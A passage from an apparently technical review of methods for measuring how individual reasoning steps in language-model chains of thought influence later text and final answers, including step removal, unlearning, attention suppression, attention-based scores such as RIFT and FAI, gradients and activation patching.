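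Removing one step can also leave the answer unchanged because other steps still lead to it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) concedes that if a model reasons by several routes, step removal would make its steps look decorative even if the model used every route. Altering the earlier text is meant to deal with this, but the question itself stays the same. If a model can solve an easy problem without written reasoning, it may recover the answer from the question whatever the trace contains, and every step will get a low score. This is likely to be common when a frontier model works on the MATH benchmark.

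Deleting half the steps together tests redundancy better than altering one at a time, and greedy removal, which keeps deleting steps as long as the answer stays the same, is more thorough still. Neither method solves the problem that an early plan can have a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect. Asking for the answer right after the plan gives the model no chance to carry it out, and deleting the plan from the finished trace leaves the work it led to in place. Both tests would make the plan look decorative, even if the model would never have done that work without it.

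A low score means that changing the numbers in a step, or deleting the step if it has none, would hardly change the answer if the model had to give it immediately afterward. A low score is most informative for steps near the end of a trace that restate or check a numerical result, and almost uninformative for an early plan.

### Removing a step from the model's weights

A model can still use a fact deleted from its trace if that fact is also stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. For example, deleting the sentence that says copper conducts electricity doesn't stop the model from using that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove a step's content from the weights instead of the text.

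The researchers had four models of up to 8 billion parameters write short traces for multiple-choice questions. For each sentence in a trace, they briefly retrained a fresh copy of the model to make the sentence's main words less likely, changing only the parts of the network thought to store facts. They then had the altered model answer the same question without writing a trace. If retraining on any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the trace as faithful.

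They checked the method in two ways. The unlearned sentences became about 20% to 70% less probable, depending on the model and the questions. On other questions from the same set, the altered models gave the same answer as before at least 94.8% of the time on average, and their MMLU scores hardly changed.

Unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, the rates were 39.6% for unlearning and 16.2% for inserting a mistake. Inserting a mistake changed the answer more often for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, at 49.7% compared with 22.2% for unlearning.

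Side effects of unlearning may account for some of the changed answers. If each round of unlearning alters 3% of answers to unrelated questions, and the rounds are independent, about 14% of five-sentence traces would contain at least one such change by chance. Tutek and colleagues also found that stronger unlearning went with more changed answers (correlation 0.935). They take this as a sign that the traces were generally faithful, but stronger unlearning would also be expected to cause more accidental damage.

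They give three possible reasons for an answer staying the same: the unlearning failed, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the trace did not reflect how the model reached it. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes they found came from unlearning the intended content.

The test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace, and the altered model answers without the original trace. The test can show that the model relies on a fact mentioned in the trace, but not that writing the fact down affected the answer. A model might rely on having learned that copper conducts electricity and still give the same answer if the trace had not included the sentence about copper.

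## Removing a step and re-scoring the text that followed

Forcing an answer shows how a step affects the answer at that moment, but not which later steps depend on it. To find out, an experimenter can take a finished trace, delete or hide one step, keep the later text as written, and run the model on the result once. If a later sentence becomes much less likely, the removed step had a direct effect on it.

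This takes far less compute than resampling. For the 144-sentence trace in the earlier estimate, hiding each sentence in turn requires the model to read about 600,000 tokens, while resampling requires it to generate roughly 30 million.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues hid each sentence by blocking attention to it from all later tokens, in every layer and head. At each later token, they computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the block. They then averaged the logarithms of these divergences over each later sentence.

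The logarithm can change the ranking. Suppose that hiding one sentence produces a divergence of 2 on one token of a later four-token sentence and 0.01 on each of the other three, while hiding a different sentence produces 0.1 on all four. The first sentence ranks higher by the plain average (0.51 against 0.10), but the second ranks higher by the average of the logarithms (−2.3 against −3.3). Wei and colleagues point out that the paper describes the logarithm but the published code leaves it out, so it is unclear which version produced the published results.

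Blocking attention to a sentence is nearly the same as deleting it, because either way later tokens get no information from it. The main difference is that deletion moves the later text up, whereas blocking leaves a gap. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) used both methods on 325 sets of texts to estimate how much one text reveals about another, and got 0.84 bits per token with deletion and 6.68 with blocking. That test hid entire texts, so hiding one sentence of a long trace may cause much less distortion.

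Bogdan and colleagues say their method assumes that token probabilities capture what a sentence means and that the model still behaves normally when one of its sentences is hidden. They list the second assumption as a limitation because the model never receives such input in ordinary use.

### Agreement with resampling

Because of these assumptions, Bogdan and colleagues compared the scores with the sentence-to-sentence effects they had measured by resampling. The two were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces. The mean rank correlation was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27) for all pairs of sentences and 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

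They call these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and measures total effects instead of direct ones. Both points are fair. If chance accounted for three-quarters of the variation in the resampling scores, even a perfect measure of the same effects would correlate with them at only 0.5. But they don't report how much of the variation is due to chance, which they could have estimated by scoring two halves of the rollouts separately. Without a correction for noise, a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The two methods seem to detect something in common, but the agreement is too weak for suppression to replace resampling.

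Distance may explain part of the correlation between the effects of hiding a step and those measured by resampling. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, hid steps in additions worked out by the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Hiding a step changed the predictions for the next step by an average divergence of 1.42 per token, compared with 0.02 for steps at least 11 places later. If effects measured by resampling also fade with distance, the two measures would correlate even if neither had identified a logical connection. Looking only at pairs fewer than five sentences apart doesn't rule this out, because influence tends to fall fastest over the first few steps.

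Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *ReasoningFlow*. They used language models to label the links between steps in reasoning traces, such as the link from a premise to its conclusion, and checked whether attention suppression could predict those links. For two models with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, attention suppression did better than chance but not significantly better than picking the nearest earlier steps. The researchers also examined 30 of the highest-scoring pairs of steps that had no labeled link, and only 23% were labeling errors.

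A map of high suppression scores is therefore a poor guide to the structure of an argument. The scores may still be accurate, because one step can affect the wording of another without any logical connection between them.

### The base-16 trace

Bogdan and colleagues used suppression to map the trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. In that trace, the decimal conversion gives 19 digits, but the earlier answer was 20. The text that follows points out the conflict, repeats the arithmetic, and finally suggests that leading zeros don't count.

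Several peaks in the scores fit this explanation. Sentence 12, in which the model decided to check its answer of 20, affected both the later statement that the answer was now 19 and the suggestion about leading zeros. Sentence 32, in which the model first reached the decimal value of 419,430, affected the decision to check the calculations and the later conclusion, "That seems correct."

These links are plausible, but Bogdan and colleagues picked them from about 2,700 possible pairs in a single trace, and some have simpler explanations. For example, sentence 12 mentions a leading zero, so it may have made the later phrase more likely just by containing the words.

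None of the listed links involves sentence 13, which resampling had identified as the turning point. Hiding that sentence, which proposes converting to decimal, leaves the whole conversion in place, so a measure of direct effects could easily miss its importance.

### AttriCoT

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, deletes text instead of blocking attention to it, and re-scores only the tokens the model actually wrote. It divides the question, the trace and the final answer into units. In their experiments, a unit of reasoning ended at a blank line, and they merged neighboring units when a trace had more than 100.

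The program deletes one unit, runs the model over the remaining text, and computes the mean log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. It repeats this for every unit, an approach called leave-one-out. It then fits a linear model to the results for each unit t:

mean log-probability of unit t = γ(t) + Σ β(u, t) × I(u)

The sum covers every unit u before t, including those in the question. I(u) is 1 if unit u is present and 0 if it is not. The coefficient β(u, t) is the influence score of u on t, and γ(t) is a constant. The program fits the coefficients by least-squares regression.

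In the default version, the regression adds nothing because β(u, t) is just the drop in the mean log-probability of t when the program deletes u. For a unit with ten units before it, the regression fits eleven numbers (ten coefficients and the constant) to eleven distinct results (one from the original text and ten from deletions), so the fit is exact. If the mean is −0.20 with u and −0.95 without it, the score is 0.75, which corresponds to a fall in the typical token's probability from 82% to 39%. A negative score means that deleting u made t more likely.

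Regression matters only in a second version, which also deletes randomly chosen pairs of units and takes twice as many passes. This version could in principle correct for units that duplicate each other, but its rankings were barely better in Wei and colleagues' tests. That may be because the program tests only a small fraction of the possible pairs and the linear model has no term for how two units interact.

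The scores form a matrix in which a unit's row shows what it influenced and its column shows what influenced it. Filling the matrix takes only one pass per unit, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units.

AttriCoT and the KL score can give conflicting results for the same deletion. Suppose the model gave a probability of 60% to the token it wrote and 40% to one alternative, and hiding a step changes these to 95% and 5%. The KL divergence is 0.56, which suggests a sizable influence. But the log-probability of the written token has risen, so AttriCoT's score would be −0.46.

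When Dalton hid steps in the last fifth of a trace, the distributions over the answer's tokens changed by an average of 0.29 to 0.49, depending on the model's stage of training. But the answer the trace actually gave became more likely on average. A large KL score therefore doesn't show that the text depended on the hidden step.

### Testing the rankings

Wei and colleagues compared methods using perturbation curves. For each unit, a method ranks all the earlier units by influence. The experimenter deletes the top-ranked one, then the top two, and so on up to the top 20%, and records how far the unit's mean log-probability falls each time. A good ranking should produce a steep fall, and so a large area under the curve. The area is meaningful only for comparing methods on the same traces.

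The tests covered four reasoning models and five sets of questions. The table shows the areas for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The first three models are distilled from versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Ranking method | Llama-8B (distilled) | Qwen-14B (distilled) | Qwen3-8B (distilled) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| KL score without the logarithm | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
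| KL score with the logarithm | 183 | 169 | 116 | 99 |
| Best ranking by a prompted model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

In this comparison, the KL scores also came from deleting text instead of blocking attention, so the methods in the first three rows differ only in how they score the same deletions. AttriCoT has a built-in advantage because its scores are based on the same drop in log-probability that the test measures.

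On GSM8K and three other sets of questions, covering harder mathematics, science and general knowledge, AttriCoT's area was between 3% and 21% larger than the area for the KL score without the logarithm. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two areas were nearly equal. The KL score had the larger area for one model, the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but the difference (292.4 to 291.7) was well within the margin of error.

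To get the prompted rankings, Wei and colleagues had a language model read the trace and list the earlier units that were most important for producing a given unit. They tried the model that had written the trace, a version without reasoning training where available, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The best of these rankings reached only 43% to 71% of AttriCoT's area on GSM8K. Some prompts included an example based on AttriCoT's scores, but this consistently helped only GPT-OSS-120B.

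The prompted models may have chosen the units that mattered most to the argument, whereas units score higher on the test if they make the exact wording more likely. Levy and colleagues' human readers had the same difficulty when they tried to pick the sentence whose removal would change a later one. Wei and colleagues also tested a method that takes less computation, which changes attention in just one layer and estimates the effects. It did about as well as the prompted rankings.

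The comparison does not include a ranking that puts the nearest units first. Lee and colleagues found this rule hard to beat, so including it would have shown how much AttriCoT detects beyond distance.

### Influence by position

AttriCoT's scores also declined with distance, falling quickly over the first few steps and then leveling off. The decline was noticeably slower for the ordinary Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles, where a model may need to return to clues and deductions from much earlier.

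Wei and colleagues averaged each step's influence over everything that followed to see whether early or late steps matter more. For several models, this average rose steeply near the end of the trace. They consider the rise an artifact, because an early step has many distant successors on which it has almost no direct effect, which lowers its average, while a late step has only nearby ones. When they gave nearby successors more weight, influence was roughly level through the middle of the trace. It still varied at the ends, but in different directions for different models and tasks.

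The same problem affects other uses of these scores. In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used attention suppression to decide which reasoning to protect when removing weights from a model to reduce the computing resources it needs. They averaged the KL divergence over all later tokens. They expected early sentences to have an advantage, so they then reduced each sentence's score by the average score of the sentences before it.

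If early sentences scored higher, this correction would make the imbalance worse. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would become 3, −1 and −1.5, because the correction lowers later scores most when earlier scores are high. Wei and colleagues' reasoning implies that averaging over all later text is more likely to put early sentences at a disadvantage than an advantage, even before the correction.

The question's influence also changed over the trace. Relative to the influence of earlier reasoning, it was strongest at the first steps. It then declined and usually rose again to a peak between the midpoint and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that by this stage the model has found an answer and is checking it against the question, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

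### What the model might have written instead

Re-scoring shows how likely the model would have been to write the same text if a step were missing, but not what it would have written instead. A sentence could get the same low score whether the model would have phrased it differently or tried another approach and reached another answer.

Dalton examined the difference by hiding the same steps in two experiments. The traces were column-by-column additions, and the hidden steps were those that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". In the first experiment, Dalton hid each step and re-scored the existing text. In the second, the model wrote a new continuation while attention to the step remained blocked. Dalton compared three versions of the model from successive stages of training.

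In the fully trained version, carry steps scored high on the existing text. But when this version wrote a new continuation, hiding a carry step changed the relevant digit of the answer only slightly more often than hiding a random step did. The step before the carry step had usually already worked out the carry, so the model could probably still find the value there.

Dalton then hid both steps together. The fully trained version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton hid a random pair of steps. The earliest version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1%, compared with 89.3% for random pairs. The earliest version lost about as much accuracy as the fully trained one, even though its carry steps had scored lower on the existing text.

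Dalton suggests that changes that look small while the text is fixed can build up once the model writes its own continuation. The evidence is limited because the scores came from hiding one step at a time, while the drop in accuracy came from hiding two. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably covered only 28 problems. Hiding both steps also changed digits in other columns, so the missing carry did not cause the whole drop in accuracy.

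The experiment shows how re-scoring can mislead in either direction. A step can score high even if the model didn't need it, because the existing text happens to follow that step closely. A low-scoring step can still have a large total effect. Hiding a step in the first four-fifths of one of Dalton's traces changed the predictions for the answer by an average of at most 0.11, but that figure leaves out any effect through the steps between that step and the answer.

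Chaining the scores from step to step would not recover this total effect, because every score comes from the text the model wrote and so contains no information about where a different continuation would have led.

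## Influence scores computed from attention weights

Re-scoring a trace takes one pass through the network for every step removed, while attention weights come from a single pass, which computes them anyway. At each token, a head's weights over that token and all earlier ones sum to one, so they resemble shares of influence. But if a head at a token in the answer puts 40% of its weight on one sentence, it is unclear what that 40% measures.

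Attention suppression and the one-layer variant that Wei and colleagues tried both change attention weights and measure the effect on the generated text. The scores in this section are computed from the weights without changing them, so testing whether the scores reflect influence requires a separate intervention.

### Why a weight need not be a cause

A token can receive a large attention weight and still have little influence on the answer. Attention multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the earlier token, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. The token may also matter little because the same information is available elsewhere, as when a trace states a result twice. Above the first layer, a token's vector also reflects earlier text, so the weight on it can't be attributed to that token alone.

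Some attention has little to do with content. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) measured attention from the answer to earlier text in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A noticeable share went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. One head in the first layer spread its weight almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation marks and prepositions, so longer segments received more total attention simply because of their length.

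As the model wrote its answer, the attention of certain heads in the middle layers moved forward through the trace, roughly in step with the solution. Zhang and colleagues didn't take this as proof that the answer depended on the trace, and went on to alter the model's activations. Other work infers influence from attention weights more readily. *FROST* (2026), for example, describes many steps of a trace as having negligible influence because they receive little attention from the token that ends the reasoning.

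Researchers debated whether attention weights show which inputs matter before reasoning models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design, and found that attention weights correlated only weakly with the effect of leaving words out. They could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights were largest on "waste" and the substitutes on "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitutes came from a separate search on each text, and that no trained network had been shown to produce them. But they found the weak correlations convincing. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered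 when other methods exist for that purpose.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues suspected that important sentences receive attention from much of the later text, and that this attention comes from particular heads. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of two sentences to get one number per pair of sentences. They then averaged the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later.

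To find heads that concentrate on a few sentences, they computed the kurtosis of these averages. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the square of the variance, and it is large when a few values lie far from the rest. It is about 98 if one sentence in 100 receives twice as much attention as each of the others, and 1 if half the sentences receive twice as much as the other half. Both values stay the same if the factor is ten instead of two, so in these cases kurtosis depends on how rare the peaks are, not on how high they are.

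Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. A head's kurtosis is fairly stable across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads also tended to peak on the same sentences. The mean correlation between pairs of these heads was 0.60, though randomly chosen heads reached 0.45.

These heads attended most to sentences containing plans, expressions of uncertainty or checks of earlier work, and very little to calculations. Resampling also ranked plans and expressions of uncertainty highly, but it gave checks fairly low counterfactual importance. The model may draw heavily on a check in later text even when the check only confirmed an earlier result and didn't change the answer.

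Bogdan and colleagues tested the receiver heads by switching them off while the model attempted 32 MATH problems, 16 times each. Its normal accuracy was 64.1%. Switching off 128 of the 1,920 heads made no significant difference. With 256 receiver heads off, accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 52.7% when they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers. With 512 off, accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 37.3% for the other heads, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

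Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, although the difference became clear only once a quarter of the network's heads were switched off. The experiment provides little evidence about the influence of individual sentences, because a head may be useful for reasons unrelated to the sentences it attends to most, and switching it off also removes its attention to the question and everything else.

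In a more relevant test, Bogdan and colleagues compared the average attention each sentence received from the 64 heads with the highest kurtosis to the sentence's average effect on later sentences, measured by resampling and ignoring the sign of the effect. The mean rank correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and it was positive in 18 of 20 traces. When the effect was measured by attention suppression instead, the correlation was 0.19. These correlations are about as weak as the one between suppression and resampling. They also concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show that attention from these heads can be used to identify the sentences that decide the answer.

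Even this may be partly due to position. As a trace gets longer, the same total attention is divided among more sentences, which lowers the scores of late ones. In an example from the paper, two prominent sentences early in a trace might each receive half of the attention, while ten prominent sentences later on would each receive a tenth. But late sentences are also followed only by nearby sentences, which tend to attend to them more, and this raises their scores. These two effects may not cancel out. Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs that position had invalidated their findings and found none, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences. As with attention suppression, a shared dependence on distance could produce some correlation by itself.

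It is also unclear whether reasoning training creates these heads. In the distilled Qwen model, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads as they did in the corresponding base model, but the distilled Llama model showed no such difference.

### Future Attention Influence

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, define a similar score for single tokens. They sort the heads by how far back their attention reaches on average and keep those with the longest reach, for example the top 30%. The Future Attention Influence (FAI) of a token s is the average attention it receives through these heads from a range of later tokens:

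FAI(s) = mean of A(t, s) over all t from s + 10 to s + 50

Here A(t, s) is the weight that token t gives to token s, and 10 and 50 are the limits from the paper's training experiments. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 29 tokens per sentence. At that length, the "future" in the name extends only one or two sentences past the token. If the model returns to a plan 500 tokens later, the score does not count that attention.

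Li and colleagues tested the score on 70 mathematics problems. They chose positions with high and low FAI, replaced the token at each position with each of the model's most likely candidates, and let the model continue by always choosing the most likely next token. They then compared the content words of the new and original continuations using the Jaccard index, the number of words found in both divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI positions. The overlap was lower for the high-FAI positions in 87.14% of trials.

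They conclude that these tokens causally organize the reasoning that follows. Unlike most work with attention scores, the experiment intervenes on the text, and the direction of the result is consistent. But the difference of 0.10 in shared vocabulary could come from a change of wording as easily as from a change of approach, and the test didn't measure how often the answer changed. Position may also contribute, since high-FAI tokens were more common toward the end of a response, where less text remains to compare.

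FAI peaks computed from long-reach heads and from receiver heads coincided 61% of the time, against 22% expected by chance. The two ways of choosing heads therefore identify many of the same tokens. Their agreement isn't further evidence of influence, because both start from attention weights.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted the score for reinforcement learning, where the standard method rewards every token of a successful response equally. They increased the reward signal by half for the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 60.4%, compared with 52.6% with standard training. Boosting random tokens gave 55.0%, and boosting tokens the model was uncertain about gave 57.7%. On five mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 42.1%, compared with 39.4% with standard training and 39.6% when random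 tokens were boosted.

FAI therefore seems to contain information that is useful for training. This doesn't yet show that it measures influence, since a token might be worth reinforcing because it is hard to get right, regardless of its effect on later text. Other training methods, including *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) and *AnchorCredit* (2026), use attention in the same way. Getting the weights usually takes extra computation, because fast implementations of attention don't store them. *AnchorCredit* needs an extra pass to recover them, which takes up 13.45% of each training step's time.

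### Following attention through the layers

Receiver heads and FAI count only direct links. Information can also move from one token to a second in an early layer and from the second to the answer in a later one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two scores that include such indirect routes. Both start from a network of links between each layer and the next, where the link from token j to token i has the strength

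c(i, j) = ½ × A(i, j) if i and j are different tokens

c(i, i) = ½ × (A(i, i) + 1)

A is the attention weight averaged over the heads in that layer. The added 1 stands for the residual connection, which carries each token's vector forward to the next layer. A route from an earlier token to the answer uses one link per layer, and each link leads to the same token or a later one.

Attention rollout multiplies the connection strengths along each route from the token to the answer, then adds the products for all routes. Attention flow treats the strengths as pipe capacities and finds the largest amount that could flow from the token to the answer. Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small six-layer network that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. The mean rank correlation with this effect was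 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

In that network, every word could receive information from words on both sides, but language models that generate text pass information only forward. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both scores would favor early tokens in such models unless researchers corrected for it.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use the same network of links but score a token by its single best route. They treat 1/c as the electrical resistance of a link, so a weak link has a high resistance, and add up the resistances along the route:

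R(route) = sum of 1/c over the links in the route

RIFT(s) = 1 / (the lowest R of any route from s to the answer position)

Take a three-layer model in which each token's attention weight on itself is 0.5. Staying in place for one layer then has a strength of 0.75 and a resistance of 1.33. Suppose the attention weight from the answer position to token X is 0.4 in one layer. That link has a strength of 0.2 and a resistance of 5, so the route has a total resistance of 1.33 + 5 + 1.33 = 7.67 and X scores 0.13. If token Y instead receives a weight of 0.05 in every layer, its best direct route has a resistance of 40 + 2.67 = 42.67, and Y scores 0.02 unless an indirect route has lower resistance. Having a weak link in every layer doesn't raise Y's score, because a route needs only one of them.

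A program can find the best route from every token to the answer in one sweep. It starts at the answer position in the last layer and works down through the layers, recording the lowest resistance from each token to the answer.

### Why adding up routes favors early tokens

In a model with two layers, information from the token just before the answer position has two possible routes, since it can move in the first layer or in the second. Information from three tokens back has those two options and can also stop at either of the two tokens in between, which makes four routes. In general, for a model with L layers and a token d places before the answer position, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient

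N = C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

In a 28-layer model, the previous token has 28 routes and a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. If all links were equally strong, a token's rollout score would be proportional to its number of routes, and its flow score would be proportional to d + 1, where d is how many places back the token is. RIFT would give every token the same score, because every route has the same number of links.

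Real links are far from equal, but a related argument applies to flow. In the last layer, flow from a token can enter the answer position only from that token's own position or a later one. An earlier token can use every final link available to a later token, plus others, so its flow has a higher upper limit. In one of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, the flow exactly equaled this limit.

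In 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from first to last, regardless of their content. In a Llama model, the correlation between a token's attention flow score and its closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55, meaning that earlier tokens tended to score higher. For rollout, the correlation ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all the models.

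### Comparing the scores with token replacement

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were synthetic lookup tasks. For example, a prompt might contain records such as "river: M" among lines of filler, and the model had to give the letter paired with one of the words. Some tasks required two lookups in a row. In others, a word was listed twice and the model had to give its first value. The remaining prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers were single words from the text.

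The researchers chose 12 source tokens in each prompt from relevant records, other records and filler. They replaced each token with a random one of the same kind, such as a letter with a different letter, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They repeated this with a second random replacement and averaged the sizes of the two changes. This average was the label that a good score should predict.

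The mean rank correlation between the two replacements of a token ranged from 0.59 to 0.71 across the nine sets of prompts, so a single replacement is a noisy measure. Jin and colleagues developed RIFT on separate prompts, then froze the code and the success criteria before computing any labels for the 576 test prompts. The table gives the mean rank correlation with the labels for each kind of task.

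| Task | Prompts | Agreement of two replacements | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Closeness to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two lookups | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Across the nine sets, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and it beat rollout, flow and closeness in all 27 comparisons. Once the attention weights were available, RIFT scored a whole Wikipedia prompt in about a millisecond, while replacing every token took 4.4 seconds with one model and 11.4 with another. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also found that rollout agreed less well with interventions than a richer score did, so rollout's weakness isn't limited to these tasks.

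Jin and colleagues emphasize that RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. This comparison makes RIFT look closer to perfect than it is, because a single replacement is a poor predictor. They roughly estimate that a perfect score would have a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the averaged labels (the noise ceiling). RIFT's correlation was about 60% to 75% of that ceiling.

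Much of RIFT's success came from separating relevant records from irrelevant ones. On the synthetic tasks, scoring each token 1 if it was in a relevant record and 0 otherwise would have correlated with the labels at 0.65 to 0.70, better than RIFT did. Among tokens outside those records, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although the effects there were small and the labels much noisier. RIFT did better on the Wikipedia questions, where it beat a similar yes-or-no score and reached 0.42 to 0.44 on the remaining words.

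The search through the layers also mattered less than one might expect. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route from the token that held the answer was a single jump to the answer position. Scoring each token by the largest weight the answer position gave it in any layer came within 0.03 to 0.20 of RIFT's correlation. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels through a few strong links, and that scores that add up all routes obscure these links by including many weak ones.

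### From short prompts to reasoning traces

These prompts were at most 307 tokens long, and every answer was a single token. RIFT was therefore tested only on short retrieval tasks, not on long reasoning traces. Applying it to a long trace would be feasible but no longer trivial. For a 4,200-token trace and a 48-layer model, the program would need about 850 million attention weights, even after averaging over heads.

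The correlation of 0.22 that Bogdan and colleagues found on traces is much lower than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.68, but the correlations measure different things. In a retrieval prompt, the model writes nothing between the source token and the answer, so replacing "M" with "K" can affect the answer only through the network's internal links, which include attention. Resampling also captures effects that pass through newly written text, which the attention weights in the original trace can't reflect.

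The retrieval tasks also put the answer in one place, and the model has to copy it from there. A reasoning trace often states a result several times, so when the model generates later text, it can attend heavily to one statement without needing it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a model to predict from attention weights what happens when parts of the input are removed. It identifies a similar limitation, which is that the weights don't account for interactions between tokens.

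The choice of tokens probably widened the gap. Jin and colleagues deliberately included the tokens that held the answer, and a high correlation is easier to get when a few effects are large and the rest are close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues included all the sentences that had enough later text, most of which probably had small effects. RIFT's correlations of 0.19 to 0.33 on the less relevant tokens of the synthetic prompts are not far from the 0.22 that Bogdan and colleagues found.

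The scores also differ. RIFT measures a token's best route to one position, while a receiver-head score averages over dozens of heads, all the tokens in a sentence and most of the later text. A single strong link from one number to another could disappear in that average. Running RIFT on the traces that Bogdan and colleagues used, and comparing it with both attention suppression and resampling, would help separate these explanations. If RIFT agreed well with suppression but poorly with resampling, the main problem would be the text in between.

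## Influence scores computed from gradients and internal activations

Attention is only one of the operations that connect a reasoning token to the answer. A gradient accounts for all of them and takes little compute. After one forward pass over a finished trace, a single backward pass gives the slope of the answer's probability with respect to every internal activation. Researchers also copy or erase internal vectors directly, which takes more compute but measures an actual change in the output.

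### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F be the log-probability of the answer and h the vector at some token. The gradient of F is a list of slopes, one for each number in h, and each slope gives the rate at which F would change if that number changed slightly. To estimate the effect of setting the whole vector to zero, a program multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products:

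F(h) − F(0) ≈ Σₖ hₖ × ∂F/∂hₖ

The estimate assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way from h to zero, but they often change because probabilities level off when a model is nearly certain. For example, if there are two possible answers and a token raises the correct one's lead in score from −2 to 4, its probability rises from 12% to 98%. Removing the token would lower the log-probability by 2.11. But the slope at a lead of 4 is only 0.018, so the estimated drop is 6 × 0.018, or 0.11, and a token that decides the answer gets a score close to zero.

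Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline h′, such as a vector of zeros, to h:

IG = Σₖ (hₖ − h′ₖ) × (average of ∂F/∂hₖ between h′ and h)

In the example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points gives an estimate of 2.10. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, and the result depends on the choice of baseline. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies integrated gradients to every token of a trace, pools the scores by segment, and records their overall size and how consistent their direction is.

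*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model with and without the tokens of interest and replaces each tangent slope with a secant, the slope of the line between the two observed points. In the example, the secant slope is 2.11 / 6, or 0.35. A single backward pass combines these slopes through the network, and the resulting scores add up exactly to the measured difference.

All these methods keep the written text fixed, so changing one token's vector can change the vectors at later tokens but not the tokens themselves. The scores therefore estimate direct effects.

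### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a change instead of estimating it from slopes. An experimenter runs the model on two similar texts that lead to different answers, copies the vector at one position and layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. If D is the difference in score between the two answers, the effect is

effect = (D after patching − D in the second run) / (D in the first run − D in the second run)

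A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the first run's preference.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to follow up their attention measurements on distilled R1 models. They wrote dozens of question pairs, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon. They standardized the trace endings so that positions matched, then patched the reasoning token containing the result.

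The effect reached about 0.5, then faded in the later layers, at about the same depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. The result therefore seems to move from the trace to the answer position in the middle layers, where Zhang and colleagues had found heads that track the reasoning.

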